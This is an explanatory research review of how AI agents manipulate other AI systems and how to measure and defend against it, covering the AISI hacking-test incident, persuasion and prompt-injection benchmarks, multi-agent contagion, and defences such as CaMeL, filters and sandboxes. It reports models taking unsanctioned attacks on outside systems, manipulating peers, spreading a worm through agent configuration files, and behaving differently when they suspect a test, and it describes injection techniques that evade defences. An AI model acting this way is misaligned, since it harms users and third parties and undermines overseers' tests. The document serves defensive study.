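The AISI incident shows that AI agents can manipulate other AI systems without being told to, but its numbers are a poor measure of how often this happens. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These figures include attacks on people, and they come from a hacking test with the usual filters turned off. The runs were also not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

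Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the behaviour would recur in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

| Model | Simulated runs | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
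| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The behaviour is therefore not limited to one model or developer. But the results do not separate attempts to manipulate AI systems from other attacks. The newer Claude models may also have had low rates because they recognised the test. They often reasoned that it might be checking their alignment, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

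Rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in only 0.3% of AISI's runs, but according to eWeek, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its own simulated runs with the same model. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack, they mainly cited practical obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier.

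Records of real activity contain few comparable cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, many from tests and training. The company found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and no others as serious. But it first looked for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that misled another agent inside a closed system.

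Anthropic (2026) describes a case outside of testing in which an OpenClaw agent known as MJ Rathbun published an attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib after he rejected its code. The agent was coercing a human, so the case is little evidence of how agents treat other AI systems.

Outside tests, AISI has seen no clear sign of agents behaving as its own did. It discovered its own incident because the main agent triggered a general security alert by using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that only left a misleading message for another agent would not have triggered that alert.

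## How can this kind of manipulation be measured?

Measuring manipulation between AI systems requires separate tests of the model that writes a message, the model that reads it and the network that connects them. A model may be willing to manipulate but bad at it, and an agent that resists attacks when alone may still follow its peers. The best-developed tests measure how well a single agent resists planted instructions, and even these are reliable only when the attacks adapt to the target. Different tests of willingness often identify different models as the worst, and few network tests show how much the network itself contributed.

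### A model's willingness to manipulate

The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures whether a model tries to change a reader's mind, whereas most persuasion tests measure whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) argues that failed attempts matter too, because the same message might work on another reader. Counting attempts also makes the result less dependent on how realistic the test's reader is.

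In each conversation, the model under test plays a persuader instructed to convince a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. After each of the persuader's messages, a third model judges whether it was an attempt to persuade, and a further check identifies refusals. Most conversations last three rounds. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, to conspiracy theories and calls for violence.

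The judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 84% of sampled messages. It could not reliably grade how strong an attempt was, so APE records only whether there was one. On the most harmful statements, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 cases, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the most harmful statements, while Gemini 3 Pro did so on almost all of them. Gemini attempted persuasion about 90% of the time when it reasoned briefly and about 25% when it reasoned at length, so a score on the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) applies only to the model at the settings tested.

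#### Ability and willingness in newer models

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In seven of the tests, the target was another model, GPT-4.1 mini, so those results are directly relevant to how one AI system influences another.

One test told each model to convince the target of a false fact. Claude Fable 5.1 refused or failed to support the claim in 84% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused openly, but it corrected the claim instead of defending it in 64% of cases. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its overall score was therefore low because it usually didn't argue for the falsehood, and an attacker who found a way to make it do so would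 have a very effective persuader.

Dementaviciute and colleagues also compared how the tests ranked the models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation averaged only 0.25 across the eight most reliable tests, and 0 when only the five leading models were compared. Leaving out open refusals raised the eight-test average only to 0.34, so refusals explained a small part of the disagreement. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than its rivals by choosing a different test.

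#### Manipulation that nobody asked for

APE tells the model to persuade, just as someone running an influence campaign would tell it to. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) removed that instruction to see whether a model would still try. In its first reply, the small model Qwen2.5-7B did not try to persuade on the most harmful topics, even when the researchers altered its internal activity to bring out an "evil" character.

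An agent may behave differently when it has something to gain. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, such as bargaining, sales and sorting email. They varied whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation, how large the reward was, and how well an honest agent could do.

Permission and reward had the largest effects when agents could mislead others about their own plans or value. When agents had to distort facts, the difficulty of succeeding honestly mattered most. For example, a sales agent misled buyers more often about a defective product than about a good one. A test in which agents can easily succeed honestly could therefore miss the behaviour seen in the AISI incident, where agents looked for other approaches after the obvious ones failed.

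The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.055 between settings. With only six models, chance can produce large positive or negative correlations, so the correlation between any two settings means little. But the low average agrees with what Dementaviciute and colleagues found in a larger set of models.

### A reader's susceptibility

The belief probe can measure persuasion by tracking how a reader's answers change, and a benchmark can check directly whether an agent carried out planted instructions. *CodeIPI*, a benchmark in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, gives a coding agent an ordinary bug to fix in each test case. It has 35 cases with injected instructions and 10 without.

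#### One test case, step by step

Suppose the injection is in a code comment. The agent starts in an isolated copy of a software project with instructions to fix a bug. To find the bug, it has to open the source file, where a comment contains the injected instruction to run a certain command. The command includes a marker unique to this test case.

When the agent finishes, the scoring program searches the log of the agent's tool calls for the marker. If the marker is there, the agent obeyed the injection. The program also checks whether the agent fixed the bug, and the agent passes only if it did so without running the command.

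Other cases need different evidence. To detect leaks, the designers plant fake secrets in the project and search the agent's output for them. The project has no internet connection, so nothing can escape. To detect lasting changes, the program compares the files before and after the run. A separate model judges whether the agent warned its user about the injection.

#### Success, usefulness and false alarms

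Results from such a test should include at least three rates:

- Attack success rate = attacks that worked / attacks attempted
- Usefulness without an attack = ordinary tasks completed / ordinary tasks given
- False-alarm rate = ordinary tasks wrongly refused / ordinary tasks given

An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so this rate means little without the other two. In *CodeIPI*, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both resisted 85.7% of injections. But GPT-4o completed 73.3% of all tasks and GPT-4o mini only 44.4%, so the smaller model may have resisted some attacks only because it did not get far enough to carry them out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted 88.6% and completed every task.

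No model refused any of the ten clean tasks. This is weak evidence that the models don't wrongly refuse tasks, because an agent that wrongly refused one in ten would still have about a 35% chance of accepting all ten. The figures may also be slightly too favourable, because Inspect Evals published them on 9 April 2026, five days before it corrected the scoring program, which had not been checking the results of tool calls for leaked secrets.

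A filter with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts. If 0.35% of posts contain an injection, the lowest estimate for Moltbook, then 100,000 posts include 350 attacks. The filter catches 315 of them but also flags about 997 harmless posts, so roughly three-quarters of its alarms are false.

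### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A benchmark with fixed attacks measures resistance to those attacks, which a developer may already have trained the model to ignore. A real attacker can see that an attack has failed and try something else.

In an early demonstration, published in January 2025 as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark set in simulated offices, banks and travel services. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the office tasks to develop attacks for this particular model. On office tasks they had set aside, the new attacks succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in the other settings, so they relied not only on details of the office tasks.

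CAISI also found that repeating attacks up to 25 times raised the average success rate across five attacker goals from 57% to 80%. It recommended reporting results for each goal separately, because an average can hide a rare but serious outcome, such as an agent emailing out its owner's largest files and then deleting them.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, made the same point about defences. Most of the 12 defences it tested had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When attacks were adapted to each defence, the rates rose above 90% for most of them. The models and defences in both studies are now old, but fixed tests still have the same problem.

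#### The newest adaptive results

By autumn 2026, attacks from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether this meant prompt injection was nearly solved in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report from November. They attacked with a group of 16 agents that shared notes and their best attempts. The agents could make up to 320 attempts per scenario and stopped at the first success.

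The attacker's goal was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user wanted to book a tutoring session, and the planted text had to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. Because the action is harmless, a model can avoid it only by detecting that the instruction did not come from its user.

The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every manipulation attempt. The attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested. The Gemini models ran without Google's additional safeguards.

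| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Weaker attackers almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so a developer who tested only with them would have thought it nearly immune. When the attacker could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, the share of scenarios in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted all 150 attempts fell from 35% to 5%.

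These figures probably overstate the risk of serious harm, because a model that records a stray blood pressure reading might still refuse to leak a password. However, Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause harm by combining harmless steps. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine tasks, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

#### Covering different kinds of attack

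An adaptive attacker can still miss a weakness if it adapts only one kind of attack. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a test that omits a technique can overstate a model's resistance, however well it adapts the others. OpenAI therefore wanted GPT-Red to produce varied attacks. It also wanted those attacks to stay within the limits of what a real attacker could control.

Human competitions add variety because many people try different ideas. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts. An attack counted as a success if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user. Only about 3% succeeded, but every one of the 13 models failed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was rare.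 Attacks collected from weak models are therefore a poor test of a strong one.

### A network's tendency to spread influence

Testing agents one at a time cannot reveal effects that arise only when they interact. Schroeder de Witt gives the example of coordinated attacks in which each agent's part looks innocent. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, adds that a selection of true reports can lead a group to a false belief. Every agent in such a group could therefore pass an honesty test.

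The opposite mistake is to blame the network for a failure that would also have happened with a single agent. Yang and colleagues examined 44 evaluations, of which 21 studied attacks that could also be tried on a single agent. Only six of those 21 compared the two settings. The other 15 could not show whether interaction between agents had made the attack worse.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between networks. Suppose researchers run a network of 100 agents ten times, and the attacker hijacks one agent each time. The success rate is 1% per agent but 100% per run. Thirteen of the 44 evaluations calculated a success rate, and they counted different things.

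Almost all the evaluations also kept the same agents throughout, and none let independent newcomers join. Their results may not apply to a forum where an attacker can register new accounts during a discussion.

#### *Got a Secret?*

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) measured whether agents reveal more about their owners when other agents do. They built an imitation of Moltbook with 2,533 agents running on three versions of GPT-5. Each agent had a private profile of an invented owner, with about 97 details on subjects such as health, money and work. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies. A judging model compared each one with the profile of the agent's owner and found private information in about 2,500 of them.

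After a reply that revealed private information, the next reply in the thread did so 12.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% after a reply that revealed nothing. This is an eightfold difference, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 5.1. Priyanshu and colleagues interpret the difference as social contagion, but the topic could explain at least part of it, since two neighbouring replies may both be personal because the thread invites personal stories. In the community for introductions, over 16% of items revealed something private, compared with under 2% in some technical communities.

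In a second experiment, the researchers put one agent at a time into a frozen copy of the forum, so that nothing it wrote could change what it read next. They made five versions of the copy, one with no added posts and four with increasing numbers of popular posts in which invented agents chatted about their owners. This design can separate contagion from the effect of a community's topic, because the same agent can visit the same communities with and without the added posts.

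The experiment covered seven models and 7,000 runs. The OpenAI models had a violation rate of 45.3%, compared with 19.95% on an earlier test in which they answered only once. The increase is not all due to social pressure, because an agent that takes up to 50 actions has more chances to reveal something. Telling agents to keep private information to themselves cut the number of revealing messages from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. The judging model may have counted some harmless messages, and the researchers treat their totals as upper limits.

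#### The records a network test needs

To trace influence through a network, researchers need to know what each agent saw, where it came from and what the agent then did. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) recommends keeping the messages that arrive, the permissions that software grants, the actions that agents propose and the actions that tools complete as separate records. For the false advice about a software library, they could look like this:

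| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent read | The post, its votes and its comments, with the time the agent fetched them |
| Where the text came from | The original author and every agent that reworded the claim |
| What the agent was allowed to do | The owner's setting for installing software |
| What the agent tried to do | A request to install the recommended version |
| What actually happened | The software installed it or blocked the request |

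The second record is the hardest to keep, because agents often paraphrase. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how often an agent that passes on a claim keeps its source, evidence, history and level of support intact. The measure applies to one agent at a time. If each agent in a chain of five keeps the full record 90% of the time, independently of the others, the record survives the whole chain only 59% of the time.

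*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, software that examines an agent's logs after the fact to find connections between outside text and the later actions it influenced. Across 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint found 94% of these connections, and 92% of the connections it reported were real.

A record that an agent read a post and then installed the library does not prove that the post caused the installation. Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the events with one element removed. The post was the cause if the agent usually installs the library when the post is present and rarely does when it is missing.

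### From the test to the platform

Researchers who study how people are persuaded often use a model to play the person, so their results depend on how realistic the model is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* avoids this problem by testing real people, who state their belief and then decide whether to commit money. When the target is an AI system, researchers can test the same model that real agents use. But the model alone lacks the memory, tools and instructions of an agent that has worked for someone for months. Tests on copies of working agents, with their owners' permission, would show how much these differences matter. Such tests should record what the agents do as well as what they say.

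#### Scripted peers

Many experiments on peer influence use scripted colleagues, which cannot respond to a refusal or reword what they have heard. Agents in a free conversation can do both, but the messages and their recipients vary, so it is hard to tell which produced an effect. Researchers could combine the two methods by letting agents talk freely, then replaying the conversation with one message changed.

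Gray Swan tested the Beam model by inserting injections into 85 recorded tasks and letting the model take over from that point. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model may behave oddly in such replays when it inherits a history of actions it would not have taken. Kurakin and colleagues addressed this by having each model produce its own history before the injection appeared.

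#### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, or worse if it decides that nobody can get hurt. Several newer models in AISI's recreation of the GitHub incident mentioned that they might be in a test. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, that calls for new methods to deal with agents' awareness of being tested.

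Researchers can give a model the same task twice, once presented as a test and once as real use. *cui bono chatgpt 4o shows non deceptive strategic persuasion*, a small study of an older model, adapted APE in this way. But a model told that the situation is real may not believe it. A stronger check would compare its behavior in tests with logs of similar tasks in ordinary use. If manipulation were much more common in the logs, the tests would be underestimating it.

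#### Attempts and effects

Neither the studies of Moltbook nor Microsoft's live-platform test measured how often attacks succeed. A platform could supply one missing number, how many agents saw a post, because its server records which agents fetch it.

The platform could also run an experiment with owners who agree to take part. Half of their agents, chosen at random, would see a harmless link with a manipulative message, and the other half would see the same link with a neutral one. If 60 of 2,000 agents opened the link in the first group and 20 of 2,000 in the second, the manipulation would have raised the share of agents opening it by two percentage points. Researchers would need the owners' logs to find out whether agents also acted on their owners' computers, because the platform has no access to that activity.

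## What can be done to protect the agent that reads?

Developers and owners can make an agent's model less likely to follow instructions in outside text, and they can limit what the agent can do if the model follows them anyway. The limits are more dependable because they don't rely on the model's judgement, but they make the agent less useful. Neither approach offers much protection against a false claim in material the owner asked the agent to weigh.

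### Training a model to rank instructions by source

The training that gives some parts of a model's context more authority than others follows a policy called the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's version in *IH-Challenge*. The company's own system message ranks highest, followed by the application's developer, the user and the results of tools. The model should start with every possible response and work down the ranking. If B is the set of responses still allowed and C is the set that follows the next instruction, the new set is

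B′ = B ∩ C if any response is in both sets, and B′ = B otherwise

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

This rule settles conflicts, but many injections do not conflict with anything. A summary of the fern thread can end with a rhyme about terracotta and still be a summary, so a model following the rule would add the rhyme. To leave it out, the model has to recognise that a forum comment has no right to give instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that a message is not inherently an instruction or data, because the same email can be information in one context and imply an instruction in another.

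Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, on simple tasks with a high-ranking rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model wrote lower-ranking messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested them on its current version and revised them. A short program checked each response. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, GPT-5-Mini refused too often and scored 0.61 instead of 0.77 for helpfulness on safety tests.

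After training, the model resisted 100% of injections in an internal OpenAI test, up from 44%, but its score on a public benchmark rose only from 88% to 91%. Paid human attackers, who could keep revising their messages, broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%. When a second copy of the model checked each response, they succeeded on 7.1%. The training slightly worsened the model's answers in ordinary chat, which beat those of an older model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

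Larger models differ widely in their resistance. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Filters that screen incoming text

A filter inspects text before the agent's model reads it. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, gives each new tool result a safety score. *RAISED* (2026) describes a setup in which software replaces any result that scores below 0.5 with a note that the data was omitted. If a forum thread arrives as a single result, one crude injection in a comment would hide the whole thread from the agent, and an attacker could use this to suppress a warning.

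*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on pairs of web pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites that a browser agent in public use had read. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the injections and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and wrongly flagged 4%.

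A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this job caught about 98% and flagged 1.4%. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models. Its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, which gave it an advantage.

A separate check for prompt injections is useful even if the agent's own model performs it. Chen and colleagues gave models a task on a page containing a prompt injection and, in another session, asked them whether the page contained one. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed the injection, the same model recognised it when asked.

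Another kind of filter, called a probe, checks the model's internal activity for signs of an injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that standard probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations that contained no injection. Adding closely matched harmless examples to the training data cut this to between 4% and 27%.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters usually miss the most developed attacks, which look like ordinary business messages. One attack email from 2025 followed up on a supposed meeting, listed several tasks, including one that involved an employee's name and address, and said the reader's assistant had full authorisation to process such details. It worked half the time in testing. Detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, because a filter would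 have to determine whether the meeting and the authorisation were real.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removes injections. Across 90 cases, the filter cut the success rate of attacks that directly stated the attacker's goal to 2.4%, but attacks that made a false claim about the current situation still succeeded 12.1% of the time. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. Its instructions are to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. An attack of the second type would falsely state that the authorised refund was $1,074.99, the amount the buyer wants.

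### Keeping outside text away from decisions

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models. One model, the planner, sees the owner's request and chooses which tools to use, but never reads outside text. The other, the reader, processes outside text but has no tools. Suppose the owner wants to email a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The planner decides to fetch the notes, have the reader summarize them, and send the summary. A command hidden in the notes reaches only the reader, which has no way to carry it out.

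The command can still change what the reader returns. If the colleague's address comes from the notes, an attacker could replace it. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds protection against this. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planner writes the whole plan as a short program before either model sees any outside text. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, then runs the program and labels each value with its source. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules, for example that private data may go only to people allowed to read it.

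This design guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the plan, but its protection of the values depends on the rules someone has written. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a simpler defence that just restricted tool calls reduced attack success only slightly, from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent used the tools its task required but with the wrong values. CaMeL could block the inflated refund if a rule required the amount to come from the order record.

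Schroeder de Witt reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But in newer tests, where Peters-Gill and colleagues gave professional tasks to teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points. These losses occur partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before the tool has produced any.

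In the same researchers' security tests, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were probably too weak to show how much protection CaMeL adds to a newer model.

#### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that still succeeded exploited the way agents pass text to one another. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues told a coordinating agent to send someone a summary of job applicants over Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a messaging agent. All three agents used CaMeL, but an instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary. The messaging agent's planner treated the summary as part of its user's request, so the agent also emailed the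 applicants' data to an outside address.

The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter keeps all tool output out of the instructions. No attack in their tests succeeded against it, and it lowered the share of completed professional tasks by only about three more percentage points. The method is for agents that take orders from one another within one system. A stranger's post on Moltbook is a tool result, which ordinary CaMeL already treats as data.

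#### When the plan has branches

Fixed plans are harder to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner cannot see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice covering a page. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without this protection, the protected agent completed 28% with its first plan and 57% within five tries. It used about 1.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

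Outside text can still influence which branch of its plan the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises a forum has to read posts and report to its owner, but does not need the owner's passwords or a way to email strangers.

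Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this principle into a simple test, which draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access private data and communicate externally should not act without supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads spam and can also search the inbox and send messages. Its developer could let it read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person approve each draft to a new recipient. An agent's access can also change during a session. For instance, it could research a topic on the web, then lose its ability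 to communicate before it opens internal files.

An OpenClaw agent that visits Moltbook and can also read its owner's files has all three properties, and its heartbeat runs while nobody is watching. The owner could follow the rule by using a separate agent for the forum, one without access to private data. That agent could still repeat a false claim or pass on a worm, since both require only reading and posting. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not deal with misinformation in an agent's answers.

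#### Asking before acting

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom some customers will deceive. The employer limits the damage by capping the refunds the worker can give. ChatGPT's Safe Url safeguard detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

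Confirmation protects an owner who reads each request, but Meta warns that users may approve requests blindly. *AgentWorm* cites complaints about OpenClaw's approval system. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals before abandoning them. Another complaint was that permanently approving one harmless command also approved the program that runs commands, which defeated the whole system.

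#### Restricting network access

Network restrictions limit which sites an agent can reach and where it can send data. Even opening a web address can leak information, because an agent can add a password to the end of it. Meta therefore suggests that a travel assistant open only addresses that trusted sources supply, not ones it composes itself.

AISI named open internet access as one factor in its July incident. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It is now adding finer network controls to its hacking tests, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test.

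### Protecting memory and configuration

An attack that changes an agent's memory or configuration can return in later sessions. *AgentWorm* tested, on four models, which controls keep its worm out of OpenClaw's AGENTS.md file.

Written warnings helped only somewhat. General advice to be careful with outside content reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%, and a rule to treat such content as data rather than instructions reduced it to 53%. Even with an explicit ban on changing configuration files in response to outside content, the worm succeeded 37% of the time. Models often read the ban and the worm's steps in the same file, treated them as equally authoritative, and followed the steps because those were more specific.

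The researchers then tested controls that do not depend on the model. The table shows how often each stage of an infection succeeded.

| Stage | No added control | Restricted commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm saved in AGENTS.md | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Malicious task carried out | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Worm passed on | 76% | 70% | 0% |

Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped every malicious task. But the agent edits files through a separate tool that these restrictions did not cover, so it still became infected and spread the worm. The sandbox runs all the agent's tools in an isolated container and discards changes to AGENTS.md when the session ends. It presumably discards useful changes too, so the owner would have to make those by hand.

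Few owners seem to use the sandbox. Of 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, none enabled it, three restricted commands, and 51 required authentication from anyone contacting the agent. Owners who publish their configurations may not be typical. Authentication does not help when an agent reads a hostile post during a session its owner has authorised.

An owner can lock a configuration file, but an agent has to be able to add to its memory for the memory to be useful. A filter can check memories when the agent retrieves them, but *InjecMEM* (2026) shows that a stricter filter blocks more harmless entries as well as more poisoned ones. Software could also store the source of each memory, as CaMeL does for values within a task, so that the agent would not later treat a note from a forum as something the owner said.

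### One hostile post, two agents

Suppose an owner asks an agent to email a short report on which version of a software library Moltbook users recommend. A popular post recommends version 2.1, which contains malicious code. Further down, a passage presented as a compatibility check tells agents to send their owner's password file to an outside address and to add the check to AGENTS.md.

In an unprotected agent, the model that reads the post also controls the tools. If the model accepts the passage as part of its task, it opens and sends the password file, edits AGENTS.md, and emails the owner a report recommending version 2.1. The next session begins with the attacker's instructions already in the context.

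In a protected agent, the planner receives only the owner's request. It writes a program that fetches 20 posts, has the reader extract the recommended version from each, counts the recommendations and emails the result. The agent can read the forum and write to the owner's address, but has no access to passwords, the command line or AGENTS.md. The hidden passage reaches the reader, but the reader has no tools, so at worst it returns a wrong version number or some strange text, which appears in the report.

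The passwords are safe, and the attacker's text does not carry over into the next session. But if the attacker controls the accounts behind 12 of the 20 posts, both agents will still tell the owner that most users recommend version 2.1.

### Why persuasion gets through

The protected agent followed its plan, but the fake accounts still changed its answer when its owner asked what forum users recommended. A stricter plan would not help, because an agent that summarises or judges a debate has to let the debate affect its answer.

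*Beyond Instruction Override* defines an injection as content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine. In the refund case, the order record determines the amount, so the buyer's false claim about it is an attack. If the owner had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, the buyer would be the right source, and a lie about the reason would be ordinary misinformation. Software can enforce a rule about which source sets the refund amount, but detecting such a lie usually takes independent evidence.

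Attackers also find it easier to change what an agent says than what it does. In *BrowseSafe++*, an attacking model had up to 64 attempts at each task. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it succeeded in 41% of tasks where the goal was to change the agent's answer, but in only 8% where the goal was to change something in the application. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 81% and 29%. The attacks could include planted commands, so these rates do not measure persuasion alone.

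#### Independent sources

An owner can tell the agent to settle a question using a specific source, such as the library maintainers' security notices, and to use the forum only for leads. Each case in *Beyond Instruction Override* specified such a source or procedure, yet attacks still succeeded 17.0% of the time across five models with no added defence. Specifying a source is therefore not enough, though the study did not measure how much it helped.

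A second opinion is of little use if the attacker can influence it too. Foerster and colleagues had an independent model check what the reader reported about a screen. They defeated this check with small changes to the pixels of an advertisement, even when they had made it sensitive enough to raise many false alarms. In Microsoft's live test, the attacker's three fake auditors vouched for one another.

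Honest dissent can work better. In Vaid's experiments, one agent's warning sharply reduced cheating among its teammates. But the warning supported a rule they already had, so the result may not apply to a disputed fact.

#### Discounting repeated claims

An agent could count independent sources instead of posts. If an attacker uses 12 fake accounts to recommend version 2.1 and three real users warn against it, the attacker has 80% of the posts. Treating the 12 accounts as one source reduces that share to 25%. The mathematical model of stubborn agents gives this approach some support, because the attacker's influence in that model depends on how much of the other agents' attention it gets.

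Direct evidence that agents can do this on a forum is lacking. A language model can word one claim in 12 ways, so comparing the texts may not reveal that they have the same author. Merging similar posts would also discard real evidence when several people had tested the software independently.

#### Comparing answers with and without the posts

The agent's software could ask the model the same question twice, once with the forum posts in its context and once without. A large difference between the answers would suggest that the posts had an effect, and removing them one at a time could show which ones were responsible. Researchers use similar comparisons to measure influence, but nobody seems to have tested them as a protection for working agents.

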